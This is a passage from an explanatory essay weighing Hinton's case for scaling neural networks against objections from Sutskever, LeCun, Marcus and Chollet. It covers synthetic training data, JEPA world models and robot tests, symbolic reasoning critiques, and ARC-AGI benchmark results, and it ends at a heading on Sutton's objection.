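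*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared AI agents with college students, 21 to 30 of whom played each game. The top student beat the agents in games that called for new strategies, while an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 did better in games that depended on long sequences of actions or exact calculation. After a poor round, the three best students set a new personal record in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents, which tended to repeat whatever had worked before. The best few of more than twenty students are a hard standard to meet, and Hinton's claim was only about a typical undergraduate.

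Hinton's evidence was few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its context without changing its weights. The students in Sutskever's comparison were acquiring a lasting skill, which for a model means further training. That training may also take less data than his comparison suggests, at least for a model that already has a good prior. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training of an already trained model can work better with many passes through a small set of worked solutions than with a single pass through a larger set. One of its comparisons used only 200 examples.

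### Can a model make its own training data?

Hinton's reply on data, as Lichtenberg reported from New York, is that a model can train on the contradictions among its own beliefs, much as AlphaGo used search to correct its first judgement of a position. DeepMind measured how much search added in AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version that learned without human games. The network alone reached an Elo player rating of 3,055, and with search it reached 5,185. A gap that large leaves the weaker player with practically no chance of winning. Training moved the network's first judgement towards the search result, and this improved judgement made the next search better.

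A language model can't improve by training on whatever it writes. If it draws each token from its own predicted probabilities, its predictions already give the lowest possible average loss on the resulting text. The average slope of the loss is therefore zero, and training on the text adds only random error.

Those errors build up when each model learns only from the previous one's output, a process called model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of language models in this way, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Rare facts disappear first. If one document in a thousand mentions some fact, there is a 37% chance that a sample of a thousand documents will leave it out, and later models can't recover it. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that models didn't collapse if the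 generated text was added to the original text instead of replacing it.

A model's output becomes useful when something selects the good parts. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem one time in ten, and a checker discards the wrong attempts. The remaining solutions are all correct, and each carries log₂(10), about 3.3 bits, of information from the checker. This kind of selection works for proofs and programs, and is the basis of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

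A contradiction is a weaker kind of check. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability, independently, to each of three claims: that a bridge opened in 1890, that a certain engineer attended the opening, and that the engineer died in 1885. Since the claims can't all be true, the probability of each drops to 63%, which hardly helps to show which one is false. But if the probabilities had started at 99%, 90% and 60%, they would become 98%, 79% and 14%. A contradiction can therefore show which belief to give up, provided that the model's confidence is a good guide to the truth. It won't remove a mistake that people have repeated all over the internet, because the model will be confident that the mistake is true.

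In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues tested a simple form of self-consistency. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba whenever its answer matched the one it gave most often. Its score on a standard test rose by 27.1 points, almost as much as the 29.1 points it gained when they rewarded correct answers. But rewarding the model at random also raised its score by 21.4 points, which weakens the result as evidence for Hinton. Random rewards did little for other families of models, so much of the gain must have come from bringing out skills that this model already had.

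Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tried something similar with ordinary text. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens and used it to rewrite the same documents as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations or lists of questions and answers. Then they trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, this gave a lower loss than the best run on the originals alone. The best share of rewrites rose with computing, from 13% to 71% for the largest model. The rewriting model learned the task from 1,000 documents that a much stronger model had rewritten, but these contained only 7 million tokens, too few to pass on much knowledge.

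The computational linguist Anna Rogers (2026) argues that synthetic data can improve the form of a model's output but not its content, because facts have to come from people. The rewriting experiment is compatible with this, since rewrites can help without adding facts if they make the existing ones easier to learn. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a theory of how that is possible. In classical information theory, a fixed calculation on existing data can't add information, but this assumes a learner with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the best move in every position, but someone who knows them can learn a lot from a book of good moves.

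It is less clear how much a large model gains from rewritten text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, found that 32 rephrasings of every document were as good as 1.48 times as much text, and that more rephrasings would probably add little. Inserting explanations that connected the parts of each document raised the figure to 1.80. However, a much stronger model wrote all this material, so some of the gain may come from knowledge it passed on.

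In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) tested models with at most 600 million parameters and projected that paraphrasing the training text would no longer help models with 7 billion or more. Roberts and colleagues then trained models with 22 billion parameters, and the one whose data included 32% rewrites did clearly better than the one trained on original text alone. This shows that the projection was too pessimistic. It doesn't show that a large model can improve by training on its own rewrites, because the rewrites came from an outside model trained on more code and mathematics. Fresh text was also plentiful in the test.

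Self-generated data can make up for a shortage of text, but it doesn't help a network learn more from each example. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would get through about 180,000. DeepMind could run so many games because simulating one costs almost nothing. Where each example takes a laboratory experiment or a month of somebody's work, a model that needs 27 times as many examples as a person will still run short.

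## LeCun's objection: language models lack a model of the physical world

Computers can simulate a game and check a proof, but they can't yet simulate a kitchen well enough to train a robot cook. Yann LeCun thinks text will never fill this gap. He left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised over a billion dollars to try another approach. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that LeCun thinks language models succeed because "language is easy". LeCun said that they pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot.

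LeCun argues that text contains too little information about how the world works, and that predicting every word or pixel wastes a network's capacity on unpredictable details. He also thinks that a system that acts must be able to predict the results of its actions, which requires a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defined a world model as something that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. He said that almost none of today's AI agents can do this.

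That last claim is too strong for worlds made of symbols. Kenneth Li's Othello network kept an internal record of the board, and reasoning models won unfamiliar video games in about as many steps as people did. That would be hard without some ability to predict what a move does. LeCun has a better case about objects, forces and space.

### What a four-year-old has seen

To show how little text contains, LeCun compares a language model's training data with what a small child has seen. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an early version of the sum. A large model reads 10¹³ tokens, which at 2 bytes each is 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves have a million fibres each. LeCun assumed that every fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

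16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

The child is ahead by a factor of 58, which LeCun rounded to 50.

Both inputs to the calculation favour the child. A token's number in the vocabulary fits in two bytes, but the text it represents takes up four or five. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated, from recordings of guinea pig retinas, that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second, or 1.25 bytes per second per fibre. At one byte per second per fibre, the child's total falls to 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

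*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 LeCun was estimating the text at 10¹⁴ bytes and saying that a person would need 400,000 years to read it. At six bytes per word, 250 words a minute and eight hours a day, reading it would take 380,000 years, which is close to his figure. But Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on slightly more data than the child has seen, about 28 trillion words or 1.7 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

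A count of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn, since a child staring at a wall still receives two million of them every second. LeCun replies that a network needs redundancy to learn by prediction, because it can learn nothing from pure noise. This is true, but it is another reason not to measure learning material in bytes. Meta's video model V-JEPA 2 trained on over a million hours of video, more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, though at low resolution. It is still far worse than a four-year-old at handling objects, so the quantity of visual data can't be what machines mainly lack.

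LeCun's argument is stronger as a claim about what text leaves out. People seldom write down that a cup moves when you push it, because every reader already knows it. But text also draws on the experience of billions of people with bodies. *Training on massive amounts of text offsets lack of exposure*, an article from the GPT-3 period, points out that a language model has never seen a sunrise but has read enough about sunrises to describe one persuasively.

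### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

A language model can assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A video model can't do the same for every possible next frame, because even a small colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has more than 10^470,000 possible versions. A network that outputs a single frame and is trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible futures. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and the network predicts how visible it will be on each side. Predicting a sharp ball on the left gives an average loss of 1, while predicting a half-visible ball on both sides gives only 0.5, even though that outcome is impossible.

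Newer video generators avoid the blur by drawing one possible future at random, but they still have to work out every leaf on every tree. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which doesn't predict pixels at all. For video, training works like this:

1. A network called the encoder turns a video with some patches missing into lists of numbers, its encoding.
2. An encoder also processes the complete video.
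3. A second network, the predictor, uses the first encoding to predict the encoding of the missing patches.
4. The loss is the distance between the predicted and actual encodings, and gradient descent reduces it.

Because the encoder learns too, it can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of each blade of grass, and keep predictable ones, such as the path of a moving object. But it may also leave out something a robot will need.

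A worse risk is collapse, in which the encoder gives every video the same encoding. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the network has learned nothing. Next-token prediction can't collapse this way because the text determines the right answer.

V-JEPA 2 guards against collapse by computing the targets with a second copy of the encoder. That copy's weights are a slowly updated average of the first encoder's, and the training step treats its output as fixed, so the network can't lower the loss directly by making the targets easier. This works in practice but comes with no guarantee. Kuhn, Maes and colleagues (2026), in *LeVJEPA*, use one encoder and a penalty that LeCun and Randall Balestriero had developed for images:

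loss = prediction error + 0.02 × deviation from a bell curve

At each step, the program measures a batch of encodings along random directions and checks whether the values in each direction follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. If the encoder has collapsed, the variance is zero and the penalty is large.

To control a robot, developers freeze the encoder and train a new predictor that also takes the robot's action as input. The user supplies a photograph of the goal. The planner then looks for the action that minimises

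distance = |predicted encoding after the action − encoding of the goal|

The robot's planner predicts the results of many random actions, keeps the actions with the best results, tests similar ones, and repeats this several times. The robot then makes one movement, takes a new picture and plans again. A language model produces an action the same way it produces a word, by predicting what usually comes next, so it has to evaluate consequences inside the network or in text that it writes first.

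### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a billion-parameter encoder on internet video, then a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the recordings and compared it with two other models, Octo and Cosmos. Octo had learned to copy demonstrated movements from over a million robot recordings. Cosmos, a 7-billion-parameter video generator from Nvidia, had trained on 20 million hours of video. The team trained both further on the same collection of robot data.

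The table gives success rates from ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. The team ran the comparison with Cosmos only in the second laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2, both labs | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2, second lab | Cosmos, second lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% | 80% | 0% |
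| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% | 50% | 0% |

Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement by comparing 800 predictions. V-JEPA 2 compared 8,000 in 16 seconds, about 150 times faster per prediction. The comparison is good evidence that predicting pixels is a slow way to plan. It is weaker evidence that Cosmos understood the scene less well, because Cosmos had only a tenth as many tries and the first team to report using it for robot control had a rival method.

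The V-JEPA 2 team also helped the model with the pick-and-place tasks by supplying photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the goal. They tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. The model planned only one step ahead at a time.

The same experiments show that scale matters for LeCun's method too. Assran and colleagues measured average accuracy across six tests of recognising objects and actions. Using 11 times as many videos added 1.0 points, growing the encoder from 300 million to a billion parameters added 1.5, and training for longer added 0.8. On a test of predicting a cook's next action, the smallest encoder scored 32.7 and the billion-parameter one scored 38.0. PlausiVL, which is built on a language model with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.6, so what a network had learned to predict mattered more on this test than its size.

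A test of recognising motions supports the same conclusion. V-JEPA 2 got 75.3% right, and VideoMAEv2, a pixel-predicting network of about the same size, got 56.1%. Tripling the size of V-JEPA 2's encoder added only 1.6 points. However, the two networks trained on different videos, and the test kept the encoder fixed. VideoMAEv2 reached 77.0% when its developers trained the whole network for the task. A network evidently learns a good deal about motion by predicting pixels, but in a form that other programs can't use as easily.

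### Larger and cheaper versions in 2026

In October 2026 a team led from Meta trained JEPA predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, *RoboJEPA*, 2026). A scaling law fitted to the models with up to 2 billion parameters accurately predicted the errors of the two larger ones. In simulation, skills appeared in a regular order as training compute grew: reaching a position at about 10²⁰ operations, moving while holding an object at 3 × 10²⁰, getting round an obstacle at about 10²¹, and pushing an object towards a target at 10²². On a real arm, doubling the predictor from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised success at lifting an object from 30% to 50%.

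This looks much like the history of language models, and Hinton could cite it as support. But scale didn't help with everything at first. On the obstacle task, a model with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues had trained the models to predict two steps ahead, and larger models became reliably better only when the team extended this to ten steps in the last phase of training.

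They also found that their models were close to the lowest error possible with the available data, so further progress will probably need more varied recordings rather than more parameters. Their 23 public datasets contained 6,692 hours of recorded actions, less than half the time a four-year-old has been awake. Internet video can't simply make up the difference, because it doesn't record the commands that caused the actions it shows.

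Other groups that include LeCun have reduced the computing the method needs. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a world model with only 15 million parameters on one GPU in a few hours. On simulated control tasks, it was competitive with world models built on large pretrained networks and planned up to 48 times as fast. Kuhn and colleagues, some of them at AMI Labs, matched or beat V-JEPA 2 using 5.6 to 20.8 times less training compute on the same videos. Part of the reduction came from discarding 95% of the patches at random, which also improved accuracy. They tested recognition but not planning.

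LeCun and Balestriero went further on 29 October, claiming that a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size, according to Cadot (2026) in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. Such a result would count against relying on size alone, which Chinchilla had already discredited, but it wouldn't show that the small model would gain nothing from being larger.

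AMI Labs has shown little so far. In September its vice president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and gave no product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### Video generators and robots built on language models

Fei-Fei Li, who assembled ImageNet, has taken the opposite approach. In September 2026 her company, World Labs, released a model that was trained on text, images, video and three-dimensional scenes and generates complete images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) reports that the model can reconstruct a real scene in three dimensions from a few photographs, and that it improves with more training compute. A network has to represent the shape of things to do this, so predicting pixels can teach spatial structure.

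Physical laws may be harder to learn. In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls that moved and collided. The generators were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of their training data but failed outside it, and neither larger networks nor more data fixed this. They seemed to copy the most similar training example, giving colour priority over speed. The experiment supports LeCun's doubts about scaling up pixel prediction, but Kang's team didn't run the same test on a JEPA, which might have failed too.

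Robot models built on language models also do better than LeCun's remarks suggest. Zholus and colleagues tested π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, on the same tasks as their own models. It picked up and placed objects successfully 53% of the time, against 27% for their largest model. It failed every time when it only had to lift an object, while theirs succeeded half the time. They warn against treating this as a direct comparison, because π0.5 followed written instructions and theirs worked from a photograph. The recordings used to train π0.5 for this robot also rarely included the word "lift".

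The two approaches can be combined. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) feeds V-JEPA 2's encodings into robot models that take instructions in words. Assran and colleagues connected their encoder to a language model, and the combined system set records for its size on several video question-answering tests, even though the encoder had been trained without text.

### What Hinton and LeCun disagree about

Hinton doesn't claim that models learn best from text. He told Sana that some spatial facts are quite hard to learn from language alone, though he found it remarkable that GPT-4 had learned some of them before it could process images. He said a model that could pick objects up and turn them over would need less text and understand the objects much better. He thought multimodal models, which learn from several kinds of data, were "clearly going to take over".

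Hinton and LeCun both want networks to learn from video and from handling objects, and both rely on large networks, backpropagation and a great deal of data. They differ over what the network should predict. Hinton suggested the next frame of a video, "or something like that", and finds it plausible that the brain learns this way. He leaves the exact target open, while LeCun considers choosing it the central problem.

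If Hinton is right to treat the training objective as a detail, the gap between the two kinds of training should shrink as networks and datasets grow, as the gap between convolutional networks and transformers did for images. The robot tests don't yet show whether it will, because V-JEPA 2 and Cosmos differed in size, data and planning time as well as in what they predicted. A fair test would train both kinds of network at several sizes, on the same video and with the same compute, and give them equal time to plan. If the JEPA stayed ahead at every size, LeCun would be right about the objective, but developers would still have good reason to build the largest JEPA they had enough data to train.

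## Marcus and Chollet's objection: networks lack rules and abstraction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, doubts that better data, whether from books or video, will fix neural networks. He has argued since the 1990s that networks fill in the gaps between their training examples without learning the rule behind them. François Chollet, who wrote the programming library Keras while at Google, objects to how people measure progress, because a high score may only reflect a lot of practice. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles meant to distinguish intelligence from practice. Large models did badly on them for five years, then improved rapidly.

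### Copying a number

In an early experiment, Marcus trained a small network to copy binary numbers, such as 0110 and 1010. All the training numbers were even, so in binary they ended in 0. When given 1111, people who have seen these examples usually answer 1111, but the network answered 1110.

Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input that passes through it. The last input was 0 in every example, so the weights leading from it never changed. The network had learned to copy the other three digits, but each position had its own weights, so what it learned didn't carry over to the fourth. A programmer would write y = x, which holds for any x. Marcus thinks minds need such operations on variables, and that AI needs hybrid systems with symbolic parts that supply them.

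Marcus's experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because "the last digit is always 0" fits the training data as well as "copy the number". A network that uses the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks and transformers do, would have copied the last digit correctly. But someone had to design that weight sharing, and a larger version of his network would have failed in the same way.

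In March 2022 Marcus applied the argument to scaling in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He wrote that Kaplan's laws measure how well a model predicts words, which isn't the same as comprehension, and that they are observations that might stop holding. Marcus (2025) declared in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed. One of his examples was Grok 3, which had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still couldn't label the basic parts of a bicycle. He expected longer reasoning to help for a while with some problems, but noted that developers kept demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they can generate huge amounts of data with verified answers.

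He was right that developers were changing their methods. It is harder to say whether the change is evidence against Hinton's view, since reasoning models also use a great deal of data and computation.

### Hinton's view of symbols

Hinton told Sana that when he was young, explaining how people think as symbol processing seemed to him the same kind of nonsense as religion. On the old symbolic view, thinking means applying rules of inference to strings of symbols, and all that matters about a symbol is whether it is identical to another. Some neural network researchers went to the opposite extreme. Around 2014, their translation programs turned a whole sentence into one big "thought vector" and produced the translation from that vector alone.

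In Hinton's own account of understanding, the features of words interact to predict the next word. His account lies in between, because each vector of features still belongs to a particular word. He accepts that people reason with symbols, and agrees with the Google researcher Fernando Pereira that the only symbols people have for reasoning are those of natural language.

A symbolic program for family trees would contain a rule such as "if x's mother is y, and y's husband is z, then x's father is z". Hinton's family-tree network stored no such rule and identified relatives from the features it had learned for each person.

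Marcus can reply that family trees are a small domain and that a rule has to work for inputs the network has never seen. Transformers do learn some rules of this kind. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described two attention operations that work together. The first records, at each position, the token that came just before. The second finds an earlier position whose preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position. If the text contains "7 Q" and later another "7", the network predicts "Q", even in a random string. The network learned this operation on variables by gradient descent.

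Another series of experiments shows that a network's ability to combine words by rule depends heavily on its training. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni taught recurrent networks commands such as "walk twice" and "look twice", along with the single word "jump". The networks got only about 1% of new commands containing "jump" right. In 2023 they trained a small transformer on a long series of invented miniature languages, in which the meanings of the words kept changing. It then interpreted new combinations about as accurately as people did. So Marcus was wrong if he meant that networks can't learn to combine words by rule. But the improvement came from a different kind of training and didn't require a large network.

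### Word problems and towers of discs

Two papers from Apple claimed to have found hard limits in much larger models. GSM-Symbolic, published in 2024 by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The strongest models scored only a few points lower on these versions. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy far more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In one problem Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, yet some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

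Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied that chance could explain many of the smaller drops. The score of a model that is right 95% of the time will vary by about two points from one set of 100 questions to the next. The kiwi result is too large for chance to explain. It resembles Hinton's example of the captain and the sheep, so it may reflect careless reading rather than an inability to follow rules. The much smaller drop for o1-preview fits this explanation, since that model had more time to process the question.

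The other paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, came out in June 2025. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of steadily increasing difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models did well with a few discs, but their accuracy fell to about zero by ten, even when the researchers supplied the method. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more.

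Alex Lawsen pointed out that the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, too many to fit in the allowed output, and that some of the team's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When he asked models for a program that prints the Hanoi moves, they wrote a correct one. The output limit doesn't explain the failures at ten discs, where the solution takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Occasional wrong moves explain those failures better. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time finishes ten discs without a mistake 36% of the time, and at 99% it almost never does.

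Marcus would answer that a system following a proper rule doesn't make mistakes, and a program of a few lines does solve the puzzle every time. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues made a small language model just as reliable by asking it for one move at a time and taking a vote among several answers. It solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The network supplied each move, and an ordinary program kept track of the state and counted the votes.

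Models have since become much more reliable over long chains of reasoning without being given each step, as their mathematical proofs show. The best evidence on how well they handle unfamiliar rules comes from Chollet's tests.

### Chollet's definition and a puzzle

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that a developer can buy any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may beat everyone and be unable to learn draughts. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew. In simplified form:

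intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty is high when the test cases differ a lot from the examples. The full formula depends on the lengths of the shortest programs that would do various jobs, and nobody can compute those lengths in general. So Chollet built a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. He designed it to keep the denominator small and equal for everyone. The puzzles use no language and assume only knowledge that young children have, such as counting, simple geometry, and the fact that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples.

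One puzzle shows a black grid with four grey bars of different heights standing on the bottom edge. In the solved version, the tallest bar is blue, the next tallest red, the third green and the shortest yellow. A second example has the bars in a different order. If the test grid has bars 4, 7, 2 and 5 squares high, from left to right, the answer is green, blue, yellow, red. The solver has to draw the whole grid correctly.

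A table of which square gets which colour wouldn't solve this puzzle, because the same square is blue in one example and green in another. A bar's colour depends on its height relative to the others. Practice on this puzzle also helps little with the next one, where the rule may be to continue a pattern or fill in a hole.

People find the puzzles manageable. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set. Members of the public with no training tried the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and each puzzle was solved by at least two people.

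### The scores

ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 reached 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained this version on the public practice puzzles. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase" and said GPT models had never shown such an ability to adapt to new tasks.

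Models scored poorly again on ARC-AGI-2. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored 3.0% in May 2025, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

In March 2026 the foundation replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people can solve all the games. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with how many people new to the game need, so trying everything at random gets a very low score.

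| Test | Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% | medium reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | best of three models |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | best frontier model | 0.51% | official setup |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | official setup |
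| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | official setup, high reasoning |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | standard setup |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | adapted setup |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | standard setup |
| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | adapted setup |

Most of these figures are from ARC Prize's *Results*. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, the developer's own software preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. For Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported 79% in November, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2%. Either figure puts it ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on that setup.

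### What produced the gains

Increasing model size alone did little to improve scores on ARC-AGI-1. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, developers vastly increased pretraining resources, and the score rose by five points. The score jumped when OpenAI added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Using more computing per answer then brought diminishing returns, as o3 needed 172 times as much to gain 11.8 points.

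Some very small networks also did surprisingly well. In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built one with 7 million parameters, about 1/25,000 as many as GPT-3, that drafts an answer and repeatedly improves it. ARC Prize lists it at about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, where it scored more than twice as high as o3. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won ARC Prize's contest with 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from a winning score of 24% in 2025, using a system that can run offline and so doesn't depend on a giant commercial model. These systems only solve ARC puzzles, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra also writes software and proves theorems. Their results show that the puzzles don't require a giant model, but leave open whether general ability does.

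On ARC-AGI-3, scores depended heavily on the software around the model. The official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports the gain from keeping the reasoning and condensing the older history, without changing the model. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4%. That gain somewhat overstates the method's effect, because the team used a higher reasoning setting to replay games that had gone badly and kept the better score.

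Longer reasoning helped much more on the standard setup than on the adapted one. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the adapted setup, it was already 96.7% with reasoning switched off. With reasoning off, there was presumably no hidden reasoning to preserve, so the improvement over the standard setup's 35.2% probably came from access to the earlier play.

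The model also improved. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes, two months after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the gain to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but doesn't separate their contributions, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from a larger network.

Practice may explain part of it too. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* argues that laboratories now tune their systems to the tests' particular logic. The private puzzles are new to the models but use a familiar format. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed Google's Gemini 3 using the puzzles' standard numbering of colours without being told what the numbers meant. Chollet meant his definition to expose skill gained through this kind of practice. Practice is a weaker explanation for results on ARC-AGI-3,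 where each game has its own mechanics that the player has to discover, though developers could have trained their models on many similar games.

### Are these the missing symbols?

While playing, Astra invented a shorthand for itself. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured mechanism and the second its new length. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates symbolic models of the world, which he had campaigned for over nearly a decade. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is.

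He deserves some of the credit. The notes have variables, rules and exact values, and storing them outside the network keeps them from being blurred. But a network trained on text and tasks developed the notation and could read it back, without anyone building a symbolic component into Astra to write the notes. This is very close to what Hinton meant by reasoning in language with vectors underneath.

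Marcus has a better case when a model uses code. In a separate test with a programming environment, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving guards, and checked their predictions against the screen. The interpreter that runs such a program is, like a proof checker, a fully symbolic system that applies a rule to any value of a variable without error. Both existed long before 2026, but no network was good enough to write the programs. Purely symbolic puzzle solvers remain far behind. The best-known recent one, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It cost almost nothing to run, and it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard when they combined it with the previous year's winning network, so the two approaches complement each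 other.

Chollet has long expected this kind of combination. He wants neural networks to guide a search for short programs, and in 2024 he interpreted o3 as searching through programs written in ordinary language. His foundation had also expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, but on the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize describes this as surpassing human parity on its measure, but doesn't consider Astra a general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

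The number of actions measures only experience within the game. Chollet's own 2019 formula also includes everything the player brought to the game, which for a language model includes training on trillions of tokens. Astra has caught up on these games by the standard in Hinton's reply to Sutskever, which is how fast an already trained model learns something new, but it may still be far behind by Chollet's formula.

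Marcus's remaining argument is that such training is possible only in some fields. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he calls it a fallacy to infer from success in mathematics that a model will be good at everything. He says mathematics and programming are special because symbolic tools can verify answers and produce unlimited correct examples, whereas nobody can verify a military strategy that way. The ARC games weaken this argument a little, since they are neither mathematics nor programming and the model has to discover the goal. But they have fixed rules and a definite way to win, as ARC Prize itself points out, so a developer could generate and score as many similar games as it liked.

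## Sutton's objection: systems must learn from their own experience

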